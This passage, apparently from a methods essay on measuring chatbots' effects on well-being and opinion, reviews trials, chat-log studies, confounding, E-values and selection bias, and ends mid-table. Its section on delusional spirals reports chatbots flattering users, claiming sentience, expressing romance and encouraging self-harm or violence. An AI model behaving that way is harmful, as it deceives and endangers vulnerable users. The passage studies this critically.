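The well-being results are harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent. At equal usage, emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. The differences in loneliness were 0.04 and 0.03 points. These effects are small, and the adjustment could have created them, because the version of ChatGPT that people received affected how long they used it.

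Suppose that voice and text have the same effect on loneliness, and that half the people in each group have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and more talkative. In the text group, 40% of the people having a bad month talk for more than five minutes a day, compared with 10% of the others. Voice is more inviting, so in the voice group the figures are 60% and 40%. Among people who talk for more than five minutes, 80% of text users are having a bad month, but only 60% of voice users are. Comparing only these heavier users makes voice appear to protect against loneliness.

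Fang and colleagues also adjusted for participants' loneliness at the start, but that can't correct for a bad month that begins later. Comparing the groups as randomly assigned would avoid the problem.

#### Minutes that people chose

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28. People who used it more were lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month, and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The word "impacts" in the heading for this result, which links daily usage to loneliness, is too strong because usage was not randomly assigned. People who were less social at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

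The correlation between usage and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.217² = 0.047). The trial's heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the small average changes over the month. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so any change during that week became part of the starting scores.

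### Nineteen people who reported harm

The heaviest users may never volunteer for such a trial. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, instead examines the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of the logs came through a support group and some through journalists. One of the 19 people had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

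The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read through logs and drew up a list of things that a single message might contain. They began with 53 of these codes and cut them to 28:

- **Sycophancy (6 codes):** for example, the chatbot claims that the user's ideas have historic importance.
- **Attachment (4):** the user or the chatbot expresses romantic interest or friendship.
- **Delusional content (8):** for example, the chatbot claims to be conscious, or the user treats it as a person.
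- **Self-harm and violence (8):** the user expresses such thoughts, or the chatbot discourages, encourages or acknowledges them.
- **Mental health (2):** the user mentions isolation or a diagnosis.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message along with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher. By this measure, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

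To check the model, three people labelled each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Raters who guess will also agree sometimes, so researchers usually report *kappa*, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa with the human majority was 0.566, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. The human raters' kappa with one another was 0.613, so much of the disagreement comes from the categories being difficult.

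Agreement was far worse for some codes. Gemini's kappa was only 0.08 for whether the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, so its labels for that code are close to useless. Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini labelled as expressing violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 of 133 for violence and 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm.

#### Claims of sentience and longer conversations

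After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, as the "one more thing" farewell did in the companion app experiment.

The link could also run in the other direction if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, so that a chatbot claims to be conscious only because the user has been talking to it for hours. Or a user who is falling in love with the chatbot may both talk to it for longer and prompt it to make such claims.

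Moore and colleagues counted only the messages that came after the one they had coded, but this does not rule out an effect of earlier length. They also adjusted for the message's relative position, meaning how far through the conversation it came, and at any given relative position, a conversation with more messages after the coded one also has more before it. For example, a message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 on each side, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. The analysis therefore mainly shows that these messages are more common in long conversations, which any of the three explanations would predict.

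Another analysis found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so in the next three messages. This doesn't show who expressed interest first, because the user may have been answering an earlier declaration from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that romance and claims of sentience could cause or result from excessive use. In their conclusion, however, they write that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, which the data can't establish.

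The study also can't show whether chatbots claimed to be sentient just as often with equally heavy users who came to no harm. The logs are most useful as a detailed record of what chatbots said to people in serious trouble, including cases where they encouraged self-harm or violence.

### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Questionnaires rely on self-reports, and chat logs don't show what people do afterwards. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for influence in how people speak when they aren't using a chatbot. They have since extended the study to 737,083 hours of podcasts from 2017 to April 2026, keeping only episodes that sounded unscripted.

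To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and compared the words before and after. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list, along with words such as "showcase" and "meticulous". They then measured the share of podcast episodes each month that contained each word.

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers used a *synthetic control*. They took other words that ChatGPT has no special liking for and combined them into a weighted average that matched the popularity of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

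estimated use of "delve" in month t = w₁y₁ₜ + w₂y₂ₜ + … + wₙyₙₜ

Here y₁ₜ is the share of episodes in month t that contain the first comparison word, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The researchers kept the weights fixed after the release and used the weighted average to estimate the counterfactual.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (margin of error 22% to 63%). It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts but fell slightly in sports. When the researchers repeated the calculation on the comparison words, few departed as sharply from their own estimates (p = 0.01). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common.

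Use of "delve" then declined. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of all kinds of podcasts. By then the word was notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of GPT used it less. If people were avoiding the word because of that reputation, chatbots influenced them in this way too, but a study of chatbot conversations would probably miss it.

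The podcasts can't show that the speakers who said "delve" had used ChatGPT, since they could have picked up the word from articles or colleagues. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

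The experiment shows that chatbots can change how people speak without their noticing, at least for a few minutes, but not that the change lasts. A preference for "mug" also matters much less than a change in someone's politics. The podcast method would be hard to apply to opinions. ChatGPT used "delve" far more than people did, so a sudden rise in the word was evidence of ChatGPT's influence. Few political opinions are so distinctive of chatbots, and the news can change them too.

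### Political and moral opinions

No published study appears to have tracked the same people's political or moral opinions and chatbot use for months. Trials lasting several weeks have mostly measured loneliness, friendship and dependence. Persuasion experiments measure political opinions, but usually over a single conversation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes evidence on how chatbots affect political beliefs as "hard to come by".

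Surveys show how many people might be affected. The institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* reports that 53% of Americans in a September 2025 survey never used them for this purpose, while 14% did so several times a week. At that rate, a panel of 1,000 people would include only about 140 frequent users of chatbots for political information, too few to detect anything but large changes.

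Other surveys mostly cover attitudes to AI itself. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its standing panel in February about how they use and view AI. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker* published four rounds of results on AI use and trust by early 2026. A study at IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, invited the same people to complete six surveys on how they see and use AI. A survey that follows the same people could test for changes in opinion if it also asked about subjects such as immigration or abortion and recorded chatbot use. Even then, confounding could explain any difference between heavy and light users.

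#### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies as measuring how conversations with AI models change people's ideological views, but neither tracks chatbot users' opinions over time. One, by Chen and colleagues (2024), examined how GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, talked with people from different social groups about contentious topics.

In the other study, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021.

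They then compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Because political talk changes with the seasons, they subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier:

effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

Liberal authors' comments became more liberal by this measure and conservative authors' comments more conservative, each by 0.003 points. Most scores are so close to zero that this change moved a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile. Comments that looked AI-written tended to take the side of the post they answered, which Wang and colleagues interpret as sycophancy.

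The researchers caution that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. They also had no information on who used ChatGPT. They labelled the 30% of comments that looked least human to a detection program as AI-assisted, so the number of comments with that label was fixed in advance. The program gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed.

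A larger problem is that the design alone could produce the main result. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative based on comments from June to November 2021, which includes the "before" months of the earlier year. Someone who posts only a few comments may seem liberal in those months by chance and then return to their usual average. Suppose chance makes the "liberal" group look 0.003 points too liberal in autumn 2021. Their scores will rise by 0.003 that winter as they return to their average. If scores do not change the following winter, the formula gives 0 − 0.003 = −0.003, a false shift towards the liberal side. The same happens in reverse for conservatives.

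This error should be largest for people who post rarely, because a few comments give a less reliable average. Wang and colleagues found an effect about four times as large among less active authors, which they attribute to greater use of ChatGPT. When they tested a false release date six months earlier, less active authors appeared to move in the opposite direction. The error would also produce this shift, because the months used to classify authors would fall after the false date in the comparison year. Classifying authors only from their comments between June and August 2021 would remove the overlap and show how much of the effect remains.

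In their Reddit study, Wang and colleagues found that the two sides moved apart. Even if this result holds, it would not support the claim in Mitchell and colleagues' table of long-term risks, which cites the study as documenting "ideological convergence", in which people's views gradually become more alike.

#### What a direct test would need

Oh's *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment that would measure political attitudes in 600 to 900 adults. The experiment has no results yet and may be too small to detect gradual influence. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's answers six months apart have a correlation of 0.8, two groups of 300 would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.4 points.

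Detecting the 2-point nudge in the bypass example would require about 880 people in each group. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 4,600.

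## Confounding: how heavy users differ before they start

Long trials of that size are expensive, so researchers often compare heavy users with light ones instead. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, using a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily, and 32.0% of them had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

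Attributing that gap to AI depends on the argument's third premise, that differences between heavy and light users are due to use. But daily users were also twice as likely as light users to have a graduate degree (21.4% against 10.5%), nearly twice as likely to have a household income of $100,000 or more, and a third as likely to be 65 or older.

### The two parts of the gap

Let H = 1 for heavy users and H = 0 for light users. Y(1) is a person's outcome under heavy use, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome under light use. The average for heavy users is E[Y(1) | H = 1], where the bar means "among people with", and the average for light users is E[Y(0) | H = 0]. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | H = 1], the average that heavy users would have had under light use, splits the difference in two:

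observed gap = (E[Y(1) | H = 1] − E[Y(0) | H = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | H = 1] − E[Y(0) | H = 0])

The first bracket is the effect of heavy use on heavy users, and the second is the gap between heavy users and other users that would have existed without heavy use. Nobody can observe E[Y(0) | H = 1], which appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so the data determine the sum of the brackets but not the value of each.

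Suppose that 20% of people distrust doctors, that 30% of them become heavy users of a chatbot, and that 10% of everyone else does. The chatbot changes nobody's mind. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust doctors | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Trust doctors | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Share who distrust doctors | 43% | 16% | 20% |

All of the 27-point gap comes from the second bracket, so the gap is not evidence that the chatbot turns people against medicine. If the chatbot had persuaded a third of the distrustful heavy users to trust doctors again, 40 of the 140 heavy users (29%) would still distrust them. That is well above the 16% of light users, even though the chatbot would have reduced distrust among heavy users by 14 points.

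### Confounding and reverse causation

In this example, distrust leads to chatbot use. This is *reverse causation*, because the outcome under study causes the use. Confounding usually involves a third factor that affects both. For instance, a patient whose doctor misses a serious diagnosis may lose faith in doctors and also start asking a chatbot about symptoms, without either change causing the other.

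Researchers can deal with some reverse causation by measuring things in order. If they ask about distrust in January, record chatbot use in spring and ask about distrust again in June, the spring use can't have caused January's answers. January's distrust becomes a confounder they can adjust for, since it affects both use and the later outcome. Perlis and colleagues had only one survey, so they couldn't do this. They write that their results fit depression leading people to use AI just as well as AI use leading to depression, and that possibly neither causes the other.

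Studies that survey people twice disagree on whether poor mental health leads to dependence on AI or the reverse. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, partly through a wish to escape or to socialise, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The journal received the manuscript in September 2023, so both surveys date from ChatGPT's first year or earlier. More recent evidence is scarce, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls longitudinal research on adolescents "especially limited".

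*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. In contrast to the earlier evidence, sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

However, adjusting for people's answers to the first survey doesn't remove *time-varying confounders*, such as a bereavement later that year. Someone whose partner dies in March may turn to the app in April, see fewer friends over the summer and feel worse by the following winter.

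Use and mood can also affect each other over time. Suppose loneliness in spring leads to heavy use, which changes how lonely the person is by summer, which then affects their use in autumn. Researchers who adjust for summer loneliness remove part of the effect of spring use, but if they don't adjust for it, it confounds the effect of autumn use. Epidemiologists have methods for this, which Hernán and Robins cover at length in their textbook, but the methods need a good measurement of loneliness at every step.

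### Adjusting for measured traits

The most common remedy is to compare heavy and light users who are alike in other respects. In the doctor example, researchers who knew everyone's starting opinion could look separately at the 200 people who distrusted doctors and the 800 who didn't. Within each group, heavy and light users would have the same outcome, so the gap would disappear.

When people are matched on many traits, few match exactly. Researchers therefore often use all the traits to estimate each person's probability of being a heavy user, called the *propensity score*. They group people with similar scores, compare heavy with light users within each group, and average the results.

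This works under two assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that among people with the same measured traits X, who becomes a heavy user has nothing to do with their potential outcomes:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ H | X

Comparing heavy and light users to estimate a chatbot's effect assumes that no unmeasured trait influences both how much people use it and how they fare. The data can't confirm this, because they don't include such traits. The comparison also requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of person has some chance of being a heavy user and some chance of being a light one. If every housebound person in the data used a chatbot heavily, there would be no housebound light users to compare them with.

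Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Daily users still had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (odds ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Adjusting for social media use hardly changed the association between AI use and symptoms. The researchers had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they mention as a possible confounder.

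Frequency of use also groups together people who want different things from AI. In the same survey, personal use of AI was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who searched for information with AI had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. Companionship chats may be bad for people, but lonely students are also the most likely to want them.

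### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Researchers who observe the same people more than once can use each person as their own comparison. A simple model of person i's outcome at time t is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βDᵢₜ + γₜ + uᵢₜ

Here αᵢ stands for everything about the person that doesn't change, such as upbringing or temperament. Dᵢₜ is their chatbot use, β is the effect of that use, γₜ is anything that affects everyone at that time, such as winter, and uᵢₜ is everything else. Subtracting the first observation from the second gives

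ΔYᵢ = βΔDᵢ + Δγ + Δuᵢ

αᵢ has dropped out, so a lifelong distrust of doctors no longer biases the estimate of β, even if no one measured it. The estimate now depends on people whose use changed, and it is unbiased only if nothing else that changed for them (Δuᵢ) was related to the change in their use.

Bereavement violates that condition. Suppose 1,000 people are light users in January, and 50 of them lose a close relative by June, which raises their distress by 30 points on a 100-point scale. Twenty of those 50 become heavy users, as do 30 of the other 950. The chatbot has no effect on distress. Among the 50 new heavy users, average distress rises by 12 points, because two in five are grieving. Among the 950 people who remain light users, it rises by about 1 point. A researcher who compared each person with their earlier self would therefore wrongly attribute about 11 points of distress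 to the chatbot.

Weekly or daily measurements would help, since they might show that the distress came first. They could still mislead if the relative had been ill for months and the user had been asking the chatbot about the illness.

### E-values

Sensitivity analysis accepts that some confounders remain unmeasured and asks how strong they would need to be to explain the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the most damage that a hidden confounder can do. Let a be the largest factor by which the confounder raises the risk of the outcome, and b the largest factor by which it is more common among exposed people. The confounder can then inflate a risk ratio by at most

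B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal to the same number E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. The larger solution is the *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) defines the E-value as the minimum strength of association that a confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the result away, after the study's existing adjustments. In one example, a Brazilian study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value for this result is about 7.3, which few plausible confounders would reach.

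The depression survey has a much lower E-value. Moderate depression was common in the survey (26.5% of participants), so the odds ratio of 1.29 overstates the risk ratio, and VanderWeele and Ding recommend using its square root, 1.14. This gives an E-value of about 1.53, or about 1.35 at the lower end of the margin of error. A past diagnosis of depression could plausibly be a confounder this strong. If such a diagnosis tripled the risk of current symptoms, a diagnosis rate of about 30% among daily users and 20% among less frequent users would explain the entire association.

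The E-value can also be falsely reassuring. In the doctor example, heavy users are 2.6 times as likely to distrust doctors, which gives an E-value of 4.7. Earlier distrust explains the whole gap, even though it is only 2.6 times as common among heavy users, because it predicts later distrust perfectly. A researcher who thought nothing could be linked strongly enough to both chatbot use and distrust would wrongly rule out confounding. People's opinions tend to be stable, so studies of opinion will often have this problem. The formula also doesn't cover selection bias or measurement error, as VanderWeele and Ding point out.

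### Adjusted estimates checked against experiments

Online advertising has the same problem as chatbot research, because companies show ads to the people most likely to buy. But it also has many randomised trials, so researchers can check how well adjustment works.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 experiments on Facebook, each of which withheld an ad from a randomly chosen control group. They ignored the control groups and, as an advertiser without an experiment would, compared users who had seen the ad with users who could have seen it but hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond.

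*Lift* is the percentage by which an ad raises the number of people who take some action. The table shows the median lift for three kinds of action, as measured in the experiments and as estimated by two methods of adjustment. Double machine learning predicts who sees the ad and who takes the action, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score bands |
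|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four out of five cases, but its median estimate for purchases was still almost five times the experimental figure. Gordon and colleagues attribute the remaining error more to the data than to the methods. An automated auction decides who sees each ad, using information from that moment that Facebook doesn't keep, so nobody can later determine why one user saw the ad and a similar user didn't.

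*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of 12 experiments, also tried before-and-after tests. These and the other methods often failed to match the experiments. Some came close, but the researchers could not easily tell in advance which ones would. Cutting every estimate by a fixed percentage wouldn't work, because the errors run in both directions. In the published version, which covered 15 experiments, the usual methods mostly overestimated the effect of ads but sometimes underestimated it significantly, according to *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

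A study of peer influence had much better results. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, looked at whether people share a link because a friend has shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these posts from users who would otherwise have seen them. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they could see the friend's post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made them 6.8 times as likely to share.

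Without the experiment, a plain comparison would have suggested that people who had seen a friend's post were 28.5 times as likely to share the link as people who hadn't, which is 320% too high. Friends tend to like the same things, so many of these people would have found and shared the link anyway. Adjusting for age and gender left the estimate 231% too high. Adding one more variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, cut the error to 31%. Adjusting for 3,719 variables, mostly counts of past sharing from other websites, brought the estimate down to 7.4 times and removed 97% of the bias.

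For websites that few people had shared before, though, even the best adjustment left a large error, because past behaviour revealed little about who would be interested. Both researchers had financial interests in Facebook, although it's hard to see how that would favour one estimate over another.

### How far the benchmarks apply to chatbots

Chatbots resemble the peer influence study in that no auction chooses the heavy users. People use a chatbot a lot for reasons in their own lives, and they often tell it those reasons. Facebook had to infer interests from clicks, but someone who asks ChatGPT how to arrange a funeral has more or less reported a bereavement and its date. A company that linked such information to individual accounts could adjust for differences that survey designers would not think to ask about.

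But logs describe heavy users much better than light ones. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week will probably mention a death in the family, while someone who asks for a recipe once a month probably won't, so adjustment would compare grieving heavy users with light users who only seem not to be grieving. The logs also contain nothing about how a new user felt before the first conversation, which is the information that matters most for the second bracket. What people say after months of heavy use may already reflect the chatbot's influence, and adjusting for it could hide that influence.

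The information is also less accurate than a count of shared links. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models which estimate psychological states from text give only weak approximations that may not carry over from one context to another. Suppose a classifier labels each person in the doctor example as trusting or distrusting, based on conversations from before they became heavy users, and is right about 80% of people in both groups. Among those it labels distrusting, 75% of heavy users and 44% of light users really are. Among those it labels trusting, 16% of heavy users and 5% of light users are actually distrusting. Adjusting for the labels therefore only reduces the gap from 27 points to about 20, even though the true effect is zero.

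Asking users a survey question before they start would probably reduce confounding more than adjusting for many inferred traits. In the peer influence study, the variable that removed most of the bias measured almost the same behaviour as the outcome. For opinions, the equivalent is the same person's earlier answer to the same question, which companies rarely collect.

The comparison of voice with text is the closest thing to a benchmark for chatbots. ChatGPT's logs showed a large gap between the two, but it disappeared in the 28-day trial. Nobody had adjusted the logs, so the result shows how large the bias can be but not how well adjustment would remove it.

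Trials of companion apps can't yet settle the matter. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting daily with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

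The trial was too small to show that the observational studies are wrong. With about 90 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. In the depression survey, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users on a 27-point scale, or 0.16 standard deviations. A trial would need about 600 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference that small. The trial's result is therefore compatible with either a modest effect or none.

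### Whether to act on an association

Health authorities were right to warn against smoking even though nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke for 30 years. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if a hidden trait explained why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could name such a trait. The risk also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, as it would if smoking were the cause.

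The same reasoning can support precaution about chatbots even while the cause is in doubt. Suppose a product has 10 million heavy users and there is a one-in-five chance that the association is causal. If it is causal, the chatbot has made 5% of them distressed. The expected number of people harmed is then 10 million × 5% × 20%, or 100,000. A measure that takes little effort, such as a reminder to take a break, would be worth trying even if it helped only a small fraction of them. Waiting for a perfect trial would prolong any harm, and a company that controls the data could use the uncertainty as an excuse to delay indefinitely.

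This is a good argument, but the evidence on chatbots is much weaker than the evidence on smoking was. The E-value for the ninefold risk from smoking is 17.5, against 1.53 for the depression survey. Depressive symptoms in that survey also didn't rise steadily with use. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, and those who used it once a day scored slightly higher. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes the link between longer daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation.

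Even a steady rise would not settle the question, because confounding can produce one. Here are the 1,000 people from the doctor example again, with the 860 light users divided into light and moderate users:

| | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust doctors | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Trust doctors | 600 | 120 | 80 |
| Share who distrust doctors | 14% | 25% | 43% |

If people who are already more distrustful use a chatbot more, distrust will rise with use in the data even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

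The calculation of expected harm also leaves out the chance that heavy use helps. If there is a one-in-five chance that the chatbot distresses 5% of heavy users, and an equal chance that it comforts 5% who would otherwise be distressed, then a limit on use has no expected benefit. The limit would also mainly restrict people who were already struggling.

The case for a precaution therefore depends on what the precaution is. Directing a distressed user to a doctor or a crisis line is worthwhile whether the distress led to the chatbot use or the use caused the distress, and a large association between the two shows where to look for such users. A cap on daily use helps only if the use causes the harm. For the grieving people in the bereavement example, a cap could take away something they found useful in the worst months of their year.

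## Selection: who ends up in the data

The fourth premise in inferring influence from usage data is that the people in the data represent the people the conclusion is about. Adjusting for confounders makes the people in a dataset easier to compare, but it doesn't account for people who never entered it.

Suppose a man falls out with his brother over their mother's will, and a chatbot wrongly convinces him that his brother forged it. A study of donated chat histories will include him only if he uses a chatbot, uses the one under study, talks to it about his family, still uses it when the researchers advertise, responds to them, and hands over his chats. A study of rated conversations will include him only if he clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The table shows how each step could bias an estimate of the share of users a chatbot has harmed.

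| Step | Who is more likely to take it | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an AI | People who like new technology, or who have nobody else to ask | Too low if confident people adopt first, too high if isolated people do |
| Choosing a provider | People whose needs suit the product | Too low from a work assistant, too high from a companion app |
| Discussing personal matters | People with few others to talk to | Too high if researchers study only personal chats and apply the result to everyone |
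| Rating a conversation | People with strong feelings about it | Too high if harm provokes complaints, too low if nobody notices it |
| Continuing to use the product | People who like it or depend on it | Too low if harmed people leave, too high if dependence keeps them |
| Answering a survey | Frequent users with time to spare | Too high if heavy users fare worse, too low if people in crisis ignore surveys |
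| Donating logs | People at ease with sharing, or with a complaint to document | Too low if embarrassing chats stay private, too high if researchers advertise for complaints |

### New arrivals, leavers and volunteers

The mix of people who adopt an AI changes over time, and this can look like the AI influencing its users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. In a daily sample of all conversations, requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks, while simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. An analyst with only these figures might conclude that using Copilot had changed people's habits.

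The researchers also followed about 12,000 users, who changed very little. The changes in the daily samples were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The study measured habits such as message length, not beliefs, and people who changed in opposite directions could cancel out in its averages. Still, new arrivals could also explain a rise in emotional conversations in a company's logs.

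People who leave are harder to account for. Suppose a chatbot harms 40 of 1,000 new users. Within six months, 30 of those 40 leave, perhaps out of embarrassment, along with 260 of the other 960. A survey of the remaining 710 would find 10 harmed users, or 1.4%, when the true figure is 4%. If the harm were dependence and all 40 harmed users stayed, the same survey would find 40 among 740, or 5.4%. A company's logs may still hold the leavers' old conversations, but they don't show what happened to those people afterwards.

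More people drop out with each further request. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked ChatGPT histories to people's records on Prolific, the paid-research site. Of 2,884 regular ChatGPT users, 767 completed an earlier study and donated their histories, and 425 of those provided data for the follow-up. Those 425 were 15% of the original group, which already consisted of experienced Prolific workers.

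*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats, so it could compare donors with non-donors. Donors were more likely to be single, told their chatbots more about themselves and had lower well-being, so their logs probably make the app's users look more troubled than the full survey does. It is unclear whether donors also used the app more intensively, because the paper's text describes them that way but its regression shows the opposite.

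*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is an extreme case of selection. It studied 19 volunteers who reported harm from chatbots and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so its selection rule guaranteed that every log would contain delusional thinking.

### When ratings change and conversations do not

Users rate few of their conversations with AI assistants. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on only about 2% of conversations with Cider Chat, a coding assistant. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users both click feedback buttons more often than indifferent ones.

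*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% in deployed products, with users responding 10 to 30 times as often to some kinds of conversation as to others. If users rated conversations on one topic 10 times as often as the rest, and that topic made up a tenth of all conversations, it would make up more than half of the rated ones.

The mix of ratings can also change over time. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in January, of which 50 are worrying and 950 are ordinary complaints about wrong answers and broken code. The company fixes many of these faults, and by June ordinary complaints have fallen to 450. Users still rate 50 worrying conversations, and the chatbot behaves no differently in them, but the worrying share has doubled from 5% to 10% because there are now only 500 ratings.

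Sorting the ratings by topic would not reveal the mistake, because ordinary complaints can fall within any topic, including health and relationships, but dividing the number of worrying rated conversations by all conversations would reveal it. If users had a million conversations each month, the share that were both worrying and rated was 0.005% in both months. If a study draws the same number of rated conversations every month, readers can't calculate this share unless the study also reports the totals.

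Sharma and colleagues considered this mechanism for Claude's ratings, but it probably explains little of the rise there. If the number of thumbs-up ratings stayed the same, the fall in thumbs-down ratings would raise the share of any other pattern by only about a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. The effect could be larger if users also stopped praising routine answers.

### Links that the sample creates

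Selection can create an association between two unrelated traits when both affect who is in the sample. Epidemiologists call a shared consequence, such as inclusion in the sample, a *collider*.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are heavy users, and 20% of both heavy and light users are lonely. Researchers invite all of them to take a survey about chatbots. Half of the people who are heavy users or lonely respond, since either trait gives them something to talk about, but only a tenth of the others do.

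| | All users | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
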